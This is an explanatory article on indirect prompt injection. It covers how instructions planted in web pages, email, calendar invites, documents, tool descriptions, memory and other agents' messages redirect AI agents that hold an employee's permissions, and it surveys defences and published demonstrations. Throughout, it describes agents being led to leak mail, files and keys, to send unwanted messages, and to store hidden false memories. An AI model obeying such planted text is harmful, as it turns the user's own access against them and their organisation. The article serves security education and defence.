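# How planted instructions in web pages, email and documents redirect AI agents, and what that adds to an organisation's cyber attack surface

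## What AI agents do and what an attack surface is

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Organisations use agents to answer email, look things up on the web, update records and write software, and often let them work through an employee's own accounts. In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker puts text in a web page, email or file that an agent will read, and words it so that the agent takes it as an order. This text is called a planted instruction. The attacker never talks to the agent and doesn't need a password to the organisation's systems.

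### One email, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk at a manufacturer has an agent that can read and send mail from the clerk's mailbox and look up invoices in the finance system. A packaging supplier emails to ask why an invoice is still unpaid, and the clerk asks the agent to reply.

Before the model does anything, the program around it assembles a text. The text begins with standing instructions from whoever set the agent up, covering its role, the tone of its letters and the things it must not do. Descriptions of the tools follow, each giving the tool's name and the details a request must contain. The clerk's sentence comes last. This text is called the context, and it is everything the model is given when it chooses its next step. It contains nothing from the mailbox yet, so the model has no information about what the supplier wrote.

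The model only produces text. To get the supplier's latest message, it writes a tool call, which is a short request in a fixed format. The program recognises the format, fetches the message through the clerk's account and adds it to the end of the context. It then runs the model again on the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an answer for the clerk instead of another tool call.

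| Turn | What the model writes | What the program adds to the context | Who wrote the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for the supplier's latest email | The email, with any earlier messages quoted below it | The supplier, or whoever really sent it |
| 2 | A request to open the attached statement | The text of the attachment | The same sender |
| 3 | A request for the invoice record | The record: approved, payment due on the 14th, plus a notes field | The clerk's colleagues, and perhaps the supplier, if suppliers can fill in notes through a portal |
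| 4 | A request to send a reply giving the payment date | A confirmation that the mail went out | The mail system |
| 5 | A line telling the clerk that the reply has gone | Nothing; the loop ends | |

Nobody scripted these steps. The clerk never mentioned the finance system, and the model requested the invoice record only because the supplier's email gave an invoice number. Agents are useful because they work out what to do from what they find along the way. This also means that an outsider's words influence what the agent does even when nobody is attacking it, because the agent can't answer an email without taking its contents into account.

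The agent's permissions limit what the program can fetch or send. They are whatever the agent's accounts and keys allow it to read, change, send or spend. The task needed only one email, one attachment, one invoice record and one outgoing message, but through the clerk's account the agent can open every message in the mailbox, look up every supplier's invoices and write to any address. Firms understandably grant access this broadly because they can't know in advance which records later tasks will need. But the program will carry out any well-formed tool call within those permissions, whatever led the model to write it, unless someone has built in a check.

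### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A basic chatbot built on the same model would answer a question and leave a person to decide what to do with the answer. If the clerk had pasted the supplier's email into one, it would have drafted a reply, and the clerk would have looked up the invoice, added the right date and sent the reply.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, defines an agent as a system that takes in material from its environment, keeps track of its state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. The accounts agent does all of this in a small way. Some products are hard to classify as either chatbots or agents. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers already runs a short version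 of the loop, and many assistants that people think of as chatbots can now open files or send messages if the user connects an account. For security, a product's label matters less than what it can read and do.

Agents of this kind are now common in large companies. In the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisations were scaling agents beyond experiments and pilots in at least one business function. The share was 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and had 1,719 participants.

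The 40% is probably on the high side, because most respondents were senior people describing their own firms. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) points out that surveys of senior executives put the share of UK firms using some form of AI at around 71%, while its own business survey in June 2026 found about 35% among firms with ten or more employees. Only 18% of those firms reported using large language models, and the ONS list of AI technologies has no separate entry for agents. In both kinds of survey, large companies report much higher AI use than the average firm.

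### The attack surface

An organisation's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can try to enter or affect its systems. A web server is one, because it answers requests from anyone on the internet, and a flaw in its software may let an unusual request do more than fetch a page. A login page is another, since anyone can try a guessed or stolen password there. An employee's inbox is also part of the attack surface, because anyone who has the address can send a message to it.

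Phishing is the usual attack on an inbox. The attacker poses as someone the reader trusts and sends a message meant to get the reader to hand over a password, open a harmful file or send money.

A point can be part of the attack surface even if no attack on it succeeds, such as a login page where every guessed password fails. Security staff map these points so they can close the ones nobody needs, for instance by switching off an old server, and guard the others, for instance by asking for a second proof of identity at login or filtering incoming mail.

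Once an AI agent reads outside text and can act, every text it may read becomes a point of attack. Without an agent, a stranger's email has no effect until a person reads it and decides to do something. When an agent handles the inbox, the email goes into the context of a model that can search the finance system and send mail as the clerk. So does the text in the attachment, in the notes field of the invoice record and, if the agent has a browser, on every page it opens.

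Both conditions have to hold. If an agent reads only what trusted colleagues have written, an outsider can't reach it without first taking over a colleague's account. If a model reads outside text but has no tools, a planted instruction can still spoil its answer. A false summary of a contract may do real damage, but only if a person reads it and acts on it. The accounts agent meets both conditions, as does nearly any agent useful for office work.

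This part of the attack surface is also unusually hard to map. An organisation can list its servers and login pages in advance, but not everything an agent will read, because that depends on choices the model makes while it works. Nobody at the manufacturer decided beforehand that the supplier's attachment would go into the context. A complete list would have to include everyone able to send the clerk an email and, for an agent with a browser, a large part of the web.

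An organisation may not have a complete list of its agents. According to ONS, 55% of employees reported using AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it, and one likely reason for the gap is that people use AI tools on their own initiative. Larger businesses were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how far their staff used AI. An agent that an employee has connected to a work mailbox is part of the attack surface even if the security team doesn't know about it.

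Chu argues that every design choice that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges its attack surface. An agent with memory, for example, keeps notes between sessions so that its user doesn't have to explain things twice, but a document it reads during a routine web search can end up in those notes and affect an unrelated task weeks later. Chu also observes that an agent can do harm by combining actions that it is authorised to take individually. The accounts agent may look up what the manufacturer pays a rival supplier, and it may send email to suppliers. An attacker who gets it to do both in that order obtains the rival's prices, although neither step breaks a rule on its own.

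### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection in general means giving a language model text that overrides the orders its operator gave it. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user, and types the attack into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection the attacker leaves planted instructions in some content, and somebody else's agent picks them up in the course of an ordinary task. (Jailbreaking, which people often confuse with both, means getting a model to break its maker's rules about what it may say or help with.)

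Direct and indirect attacks differ in whose permissions the attacker tries to use. Someone who attacks a shop's public chatbot directly can usually reach only what the chatbot can access, which a sensible shop keeps to a minimum because it expects strangers to use the chatbot. Someone who attacks the accounts agent indirectly is trying to use the clerk's permissions, which the manufacturer set on the assumption that only the clerk would use them. The clerk is the victim and has done nothing unusual, so monitoring users for suspicious requests would find only a request to answer an email.

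### History: 2022 and 2023

The direct form came first, when most language models had no tools. Jon Cefalu reported the weakness privately to OpenAI in May 2022, and Riley Goodside showed it in public that September, according to Selvi (2022) in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group. Goodside asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to translate a passage that contained an instruction, and the model followed the instruction instead of translating it. A Twitter user had already used the phrase "prompt injection" in May, and the programmer Simon Willison came up with it independently in September and made it popular. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command.

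The early attacks were mostly jokes. Selvi describes people on Twitter taking over an automated account that replied to posts about remote work and making it publish silly sentences. The account could only post replies, so its owner risked little more than embarrassment. Selvi recognised that the harm would be greater where software acts on a model's answer. For example, if a forum asks a model whether a post is hate speech, a user could include an instruction in the post telling the model to answer no.

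Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first account of the indirect form. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model, and they asked what would happen if it was someone else. They tested planted instructions on Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and on code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves. Bing Chat's sidebar in Microsoft's browser could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page could take effect even when the user could not see them.

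Greshake and colleagues also described cases close to the border between the two forms, in which a user pastes text from an attacker's website into a chatbot without noticing the attack it contains. They treat this as another way to deliver an indirect injection, although the user enters the text that the attacker wrote.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that the attack could work on a product the public was using, but their demonstrations could not show how often it would succeed. The paper also forecast that attackers might one day target assistants that read email, have access to personal data and send email accordingly, as the accounts agent in the example above does. They argued that a model that retrieves outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, so letting it process a stranger's text is comparable to running a stranger's code.

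## Why a model can mistake content for instructions

Greshake and colleagues rightly compare the danger to that of running a stranger's code, but the flaw is less familiar than the comparison suggests. Ordinary software handles commands and data differently, so an attacker has to find a programming mistake that lets one pass for the other. A language model handles all text in the same way, so there is no such mistake to find and correct.

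### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. The token for "pay" gets the same numbers whether the clerk typed it or the supplier put it in an attachment. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that after this step, no built-in tag distinguishes a trusted token from an untrusted one.

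The model produces its output by mixing these lists. At each layer, the numbers at one position take in a weighted sum of the numbers at other positions. Pant and colleagues split that sum into two parts, one from trusted text and one from untrusted text. When the accounts agent writes a tool call, the numbers behind that call include contributions from the clerk's request, the standing instructions and the supplier's email.

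Developers' programs label each piece of text with markers that show whether it came from the operator, the user or a tool. But the markers are tokens too, and they affect the output only as far as training has made the model respond to them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they do not create "a hard security boundary".

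### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases had a similar problem, and programmers found a real fix for it. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose the manufacturer's website has a search box for supplier names. A carelessly written site inserts whatever the visitor types directly into a command that requests records with that name, between quotation marks that show the database where the name starts and ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early, and the database then reads the rest of the visitor's text as part of the command. A search for one supplier may then return every supplier's records.

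The fix is the parameterised query. The site sends the database a command with a gap where the name should go, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the command's structure before it puts the text in the gap and compares it with the names on file. If a visitor types SQL into the box, the database treats it as a name and finds no matching supplier.

| | Command joined from text | Parameterised query | Language model |
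|---|---|---|---|
| What the program sends | One string with the visitor's text inside the command | A command with a gap, and the visitor's text separately | One sequence of tokens with the outsider's text inside it |
| What fixes the command | The whole string, visitor's text included | The programmer's text alone | Nothing; each new token depends on all the text before it |
| What the outsider's text can change | The command itself | Only the value in the gap | Anything the model writes next |

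In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. David C warned that the similarity between the two attacks is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect a similar fix. A database engine executes instructions and stores or uses data, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model makes no such distinction, because inside it, David C wrote, there is "only ever 'next token'".

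A parameterised query can confine a visitor's text to a gap because that text should never change the command. Building such a gap for a supplier's email is harder, because the user wants outside text to change what the agent does next, as the supplier's invoice number did. Sometimes the user even wants the agent to follow instructions in that text. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file. The agent should carry out the instructions in that file, but the same sentences in a supplier's attachment would be an attack. Whether text counts as an instruction to follow depends on what the user meant, and a program can't reliably determine that before the model has read anything.

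David C also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection. Websites adopted databases widely before most had dealt with the flaw, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. David C says the flaw is now rare in websites. That is probably too optimistic, because the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI still called it prevalent in March 2024. The flaw lasted for decades even though it had a complete and well-documented fix.

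### Whistling into the telephone

The security specialist Bruce Schneier's 2024 essay, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares large language models to the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried callers' voices and the signals that controlled the switches on the same line. Anyone who played a tone of 2,600 hertz into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, and the hacker John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. Others imitated the tones that registered coins dropping. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but each change stopped only particular tricks and left room for new ones. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, so tones played into a phone no longer affected the switches.

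The telephone case is closer to prompt injection than SQL is, because careful programming at the edges could not have fixed it. AT&T had to redesign the network, which was possible because a switch can connect a call without understanding the conversation. An agent needs the content of an email to decide what to do, and Schneier concluded that a language model's data and commands can't be separated in the same way. He allowed that a researcher might one day find out how.

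### The confused deputy

David C suggests that security staff stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection and think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an idea from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, so staff gave it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging notes, and one named the billing file. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the notes overwrote the billing records.

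Hardy could not blame any single line of code. The code that wrote debugging notes was correct when it was written, and became unsafe later, when the compiler got its licence. The compiler had authority from two sources, the licence and the customer, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer would have to supply the capability for the notes file, and could supply one for the billing file only if they already held it.

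The accounts agent is a deputy in the same sense. The supplier can't open the finance system, but the agent can, and the supplier's words help determine what the agent looks up. Hardy's compiler could be fixed because its code handled statistics and debugging notes in separate parts, and a programmer could attach the proper authority to each. A model, however, computes a tool call from the whole context at once, and nothing records which sentence led to it. David C therefore thinks the risk will remain however well developers build the system. The worst case to plan for is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

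### A formal definition

Researchers need a definition of success precise enough for a computer to check. In the version that He and colleagues use, the user gives the agent a task, Tᵤ. At step t the context is

Hₜ = (Tᵤ, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁),

where the As are the agent's actions so far and the Os are its observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the context:

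Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ).

The attacker can only plant an instruction in an observation, not alter Tᵤ, the standing instructions or the model. The planted instruction turns Oₜ into O′ₜ and the next context into H′ₜ₊₁. The attacker's task, Tₘ, might be to get a copy of a contract. A test Φ returns 1 if the complete run of actions, τ, fulfils Tₘ, so the attack succeeds when Φ(τ) = 1.

The attack leaves π unchanged. The attacker changes the model's input without breaking into the model. Because the model samples its actions from a distribution, the same planted instruction may fail one day and work the next, even if nothing has changed.

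An attack can count as successful whether or not the agent completes the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks the company's browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. A planted email leads the agent to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead, and the reply never gets written. That user would soon notice. If an agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, the attack would still count as successful, and the user would have little reason to check.

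### Extra tools and altered inputs

He and colleagues divide attacks according to the tools they need. In a control-flow attack, the attacker's task requires a tool that the user's task doesn't. For example, a user may ask only for a summary of the day's email, while the attacker wants the agent to send a message to a stranger. The attack needs a tool for sending messages, which the summary doesn't. A simple program could block the attack without interpreting the email, as long as it had a rule that summaries never require sending anything.

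A data-flow attack uses only tools that the task already needs, but changes their inputs. To answer the packaging supplier, the accounts agent must look up an invoice and send an email. The theft of a rival supplier's prices, mentioned earlier, needs only the same two tools, so a list of permitted tools would not stop it. A check would have to determine whether the invoice, address and wording are right, and the correct values, like the attacker's, often come from outside text.

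Some of these attacks don't need an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside orders. For example, an agent might copy a false bank account number from a statement into a payment. So a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still be vulnerable to some of these attacks.

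### Training a model to rank its sources

Model makers try to supply the missing boundary between instructions and content through training. OpenAI uses an instruction hierarchy that ranks the operator of the model above the developer of an application, the developer above the user, and the user above anything a tool returns. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rule, which starts with every possible response. Each source's instructions, taken from the highest rank to the lowest, rule out the responses that don't satisfy them. If a source's instructions would rule out every remaining response, the model should ignore them.

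Taken literally, the rule requires the model to ignore a tool's text only when that text conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. It might not cover a planted instruction to copy another address into the clerk's reply if nobody thought to forbid that.

Guo and colleagues trained the hierarchy into GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, by using a second model as an attacker. The attacker wrote low-ranking messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break a high-ranking rule, tested them and revised them. A short program graded GPT-5-Mini's responses, and training rewarded the ones that kept the rule. The researchers used only rules that a program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret, because a model acting as judge can also be fooled.

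The training helped a good deal. The original model failed the company's fixed set of planted-instruction tests more than half the time, and the trained one passed all of them. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and improve their attempts as they went. These testers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made about 52 attempts per assignment against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original. The assignments were mostly about conversational rules, so the percentages don't carry over to agents with tools. But the results suggest that a model can pass every fixed test and still be vulnerable to people who adapt their attacks. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate also rose as training went on.

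In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) suggest that a model can mistake content for instructions because it identifies a passage's source more by style than by label. They ran identical passages of web text through a model under different source labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal numbers which label a passage carried. They then tested the classifier on text whose style and label disagreed. Across four openly available models, text that read like a user's message but carried a tool label still registered as 76% to 88% user text.

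The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to an outsider, 2% succeeded where the planted command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist planted instructions mainly by recognising familiar attacks. In another of their tests, most models ignored nearly all the standard attacks, but this approach gives much less protection against new ones. They studied models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may do better.

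Training a model on more examples of attacks doesn't necessarily stop it from mistaking content for instructions either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and suggests that a larger collection may contain unnoticed repeats of the same attack.

### Whether the flaw can be removed

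David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. In a December 2025 post, OpenAI, which sells agents, similarly called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. Six months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software flaws, still described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

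Pant and colleagues go further and offer a proof about an ideal detector that must tell from a model's internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted. If half the pieces are trusted, the detector's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of numbers and 1 if the patterns never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the ideal detector is wrong 5% of the time. They add that an attacker can express the same content in endlessly many ways, while training covers only a finite number. No mechanism inside the model can therefore guarantee that rewording or re-encoding outside text won't change which tool calls the model makes.

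The result depends partly on an assumption. Overlap is certain for single tokens, because instructions and emails use the same words, but Pant and colleagues assume that it also occurs deeper in the model. Ye and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is true of today's models, but don't establish that it will be true of future ones. The proof also doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave the decision about each tool call to a program outside the model. It rules out a guarantee of protection but doesn't set a minimum success rate for attacks, so that rate could in principle become very small.

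People who consider the problem manageable point out that attacks are succeeding less often. Schneier (July 2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted a benchmark in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios after Anthropic switched on two additional safeguards; without them, the success rate was 3.7%. Schneier still considers prevention "impossible in the general case", but says that blocking has become much better in specific cases. A reader commented under his post that the paper behind this claim of impossibility was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might not have the same weakness.

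No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, it would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also look for attacks that work and reuse them, rather than choosing at random.

OpenAI's optimism rests on finding attacks before outsiders do. The company trains a model to attack its own browser agent, then retrains the agent on the attacks that succeed. The attacking model has access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders don't. OpenAI expects this process to make attacks steadily rarer and more expensive. A later post, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026), adds that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people play on each other, and that spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie. More capable models may get better at spotting these attacks,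 as OpenAI expects, but doing so takes judgement, which sometimes fails.

The two camps disagree more about how much to rely on a low failure rate than about the facts. OpenAI accepts that the flaw will probably persist but still sells a browser agent, with safeguards. David C accepts that training and filters reduce the risk, but would still keep a model that reads strangers' email away from privileged tools. An attack success rate of 2% may be tolerable for an agent that drafts replies for the clerk to check. It is less tolerable for an agent that can release payments on its own, because the attacker needs only one attempt to work.

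## Where outside content reaches an agent

The accounts agent read only a few outside texts for its one small task. An agent with a browser, a calendar and third-party tools reads far more. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), written on behalf of Google's security team, explains that planted instructions can arrive in an agent's tools as well as its data, and may work without any input from the user.

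### Web pages and search results

Anyone can publish a web page, and an agent with a browser reads whatever it opens during a task. Search widens the exposure because the agent picks from results that its user may never see, and the titles and extracts of those results enter its context before it opens any page.

In July 2026 the security firm Intezer reported a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's programming tool. Text on a web page, too small for a person to notice, could make Kiro's agent rewrite its own settings and start a tool that the attacker controlled. Amazon has fixed the flaw, according to *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a monthly digest from the security vendor Adversa AI. The digest also lists two critical flaws in Cursor, another programming tool, that attackers could exploit through poisoned search results.

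A person looking at the page in the Kiro case would have noticed nothing odd, because a browser displays only part of what a page contains. The page arrives as a text file, with formatting that controls what appears on the screen, where, and in what size and colour. The file also holds text such as programmers' notes and picture descriptions for blind people's screen readers. An agent often receives the text without the formatting, so a sentence that no visitor could see becomes tokens like any other. Emails and office documents can also contain text that their readers don't see.

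Deleting everything invisible would also remove useful content, such as a picture's description, which may be the only text that explains the picture. Giving the agent screenshots instead would remove part of the problem, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that instructions can also sit inside images. Attackers don't always need to hide anything. *ZombieAgent*, an account of attacks on ChatGPT by the security firm Radware, points out that instructions can go in parts of a message that people usually skip.

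### Why a list of approved sites is not enough

Many companies let their agents open only sites on an approved list. This blocks instructions that attackers plant on their own sites. But many different people may write the text on an approved site.

Suppose the manufacturer approves a trade association's website so that the accounts agent can check suppliers' details. Members can comment under the articles, and each page has a third-party widget, a box showing customer reviews from another company's server. Probably nobody at the association or the manufacturer has read today's reviews, yet the agent receives them as part of an approved page.

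Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) make this argument about wiki pages, comment fields and widgets in *IPI-proxy*, and add that lists of approved sites make testing harder. Public collections of test attacks use mock pages, which the agent can't open unless the company loosens its list, and then the test no longer covers the setup the company uses. Their tool sits between the agent and the internet and inserts one of 820 known attacks into a genuine page from an approved site before it reaches the agent, without changing the site itself. The paper gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that the gap exists but doesn't show how large it is.

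A company could approve individual pages instead of whole sites, but the text on an approved page can change the next day. Limiting the list to pages with no outside contributors would also rule out many of the tasks people want a browsing agent for.

### Email and calendar invitations

Anyone with an employee's email address can send a message to the inbox that the employee's agent reads. The agent reads the mail when the employee asks, and some agents also check it on a schedule while the employee is away. Filters may offer limited protection. The Cloud Security Alliance says that a company's web gateway would rate an email with planted instructions as benign because it is harmless to a human reader.

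At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the firm Zenity demonstrated attacks on five browsers with built-in agents. In one of them, CTech reports, a malicious email led Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to extract Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker and compromise accounts including Slack. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, the victim never clicks anything. In the Claude case the user had asked for a summary of the inbox, which is an ordinary use of the product, and training staff to avoid suspicious links wouldn't have prevented the attack. EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also took just one email.

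Calendar invitations probably get less scrutiny than email. Many calendars display an invitation before the recipient accepts it, and an agent that checks tomorrow's meetings may read the full description where a person would glance at the title and time. Zenity used an invitation to attack Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and to reach files on the user's computer, steal credentials and compromise a password manager account.

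LMG Security (2026) reports that two of the five makers said there was nothing to fix, so an organisation can't assume that a patch will follow each published attack.

### Documents, customer records and support tickets

Anyone with editing rights can add text to a shared document, and a file from outside can contain whatever its author chose. The agent reads these files when a user hands them over or when a search of the company's files returns them. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* describes an earlier set of Zenity demonstrations, from August 2025, in which an attack could start with a business document that a user uploads to ChatGPT for a summary. The document looks normal to the user but contains hidden text that the model also receives.

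Customer records and support tickets are harder to recognise as outside content because they are stored in the company's own systems. A stranger fills in a web form, software copies the text into a record, and an agent reads it months later while answering a question about the account. Staff can usually see the same text, but the agent may read it before they do.

In 2025, the security firm Zenity demonstrated how outside content could redirect AI agents. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that manipulated tickets in Jira, a widely used work-tracking system, could make Cursor's agent give up API keys, which are passwords that programs use. In another demonstration, Zenity rerouted customer contacts in Salesforce's Einstein through attacker-controlled domains. The makers acted to patch the flaws after Zenity told them,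 according to Tech.co's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Are Vulnerable to Hacking, Security Firm Finds*. The patches can't close these channels to outside text, though, because a complaints form, for example, has to accept what customers write.

### Code repositories and their comments

A code repository holds a software project's files and their history. In a public project, strangers can usually report faults, comment and propose changes, but only the maintainers can accept those changes. A coding agent may read the files when it starts work and the comments when someone asks it to handle a report. A stranger's proposal can therefore affect the agent even if the maintainers would have rejected it.

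Developers can open the same files and comments, but they don't read every line, and the page where they review a change may not show all of it. LMG Security describes a case in which an attacking AI agent worked out that an AI assistant was helping to run a software project, then wrote text that the assistant could read but people couldn't see.

### Descriptions of third-party tools

A tool's supplier writes its description, and the agent may receive that description whenever the tool is connected, even if the task doesn't require the tool. The person who connects the tool typically sees its name and a short summary.

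In April 2025 the firm Invariant Labs built a malicious tool that offered a random fact of the day, and connected it to an agent that also had a legitimate WhatsApp tool. The malicious tool behaved harmlessly for a while, then changed its description to instruct the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker's number through WhatsApp. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) points out that the harmful request went through a tool the user already trusted. An approval prompt would have looked like a request to send an ordinary message.

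### The agent's stored memory

Outsiders can normally reach an agent's memory only through the notes it saves from what it reads. These notes often don't show that their content came from an outsider, and they remain in memory even if the source, such as an email, is deleted.

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that exploit the delay between planting an instruction and triggering it. A single crafted email puts an instruction into the agent's memory, where it has no effect until the user raises a sensitive subject such as health or money. The agent then sends the private details to the attacker. By then the user may have no reason to connect the leak with an email from weeks before.

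*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes by which content gets into an agent's memory and nine weaknesses that leave those routes open. These weaknesses are in the models, the standing instructions and the design of the surrounding system, so a better model would remove only some of them. Where several people share an agent's memory, one user may also be able to poison it for the rest. Chu cites the MINJA attack, which planted false entries in 98.2% of attempts just by sending the agent queries.

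Companies already try, for commercial purposes, to influence what AI agents remember. Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 examples from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic, according to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*.

### Messages from other agents

Some organisations split work between agents. One might read incoming email and pass a summary to another that can make payments. The second agent never sees the original email, but it reads a summary that the email helped to shape. A person would usually see that summary only by checking the logs.

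An agent can also place too much trust in a message from a colleague's agent. Adversa AI's digest summarises research in which agents carried out harmful tasks when told that another agent had already approved them. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) reports that Zenity used overly broad permissions on an Amazon platform to get from one redirected agent to all the others in the same account and region.

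### Four demonstrations from July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the technology site The Next Web gathered four pieces of research published within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argued that they all exposed the same flaw. Adversa AI, in its digest, said more specifically that the entry point was always "content the agent read". This was true of only one, an attack on an agent's memory. The others involved a forged click, a tampered model and a count of changes to connectors.

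Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, a small program added to the browser. The firm Manifold Security found that another extension could start tasks in it. Claude for Chrome accepts nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. It starts a task when the user clicks a certain button, but it didn't check that a person had made the click, so the other extension could fake one. That extension needed permission to run on Anthropic's website, and by default the user still had to approve the task. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently.

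The instruction in this attack was Anthropic's own, not text the attacker had planted, so a model that never followed planted instructions would have been just as exposed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack worked whichever Claude model the user chose. Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, but Hardy's term "confused deputy" describes it better, because a program with real authority acted for the wrong party.

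Anthropic had already limited the damage in May, after an earlier attack called ClaudeBleed, by restricting outside callers to the nine tasks instead of letting them submit any text they liked. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that the change did not restrict who could make requests. Manifold reported the remaining problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem, which "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News examined the current version in July and found the flaw still there, with no patch as of 14 July.

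In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could poison an agent's memory by email. They set up a real mail server and filled an inbox with ordinary messages and one from the attacker. The attack counted as a success only if it put a false fact or preference into the agent's memory, kept any sign of this out of the agent's reply and changed what the agent did in a later session. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback, but could practise beforehand on a similar agent.

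The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases against OpenClaw, an openly available personal agent, running on GPT-5.4. Against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools and running on Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 71.4%. The researchers assumed that users see the agent's replies but not its tool calls, and don't routinely inspect its memory. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a busy office. However, these rates are for a purpose-built attack on particular agents, and an agent that asked the user before saving anything from an email might resist it much better.

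This was a planted instruction in the full sense. The attack also worked on two other agents and a different kind of memory store, and still worked against several types of defence, so one maker could not fix the problem by patching a single product. The test fills a gap, because Chu's review, which covered research up to April 2026, had found no benchmark for attacks that cross from one session to another.

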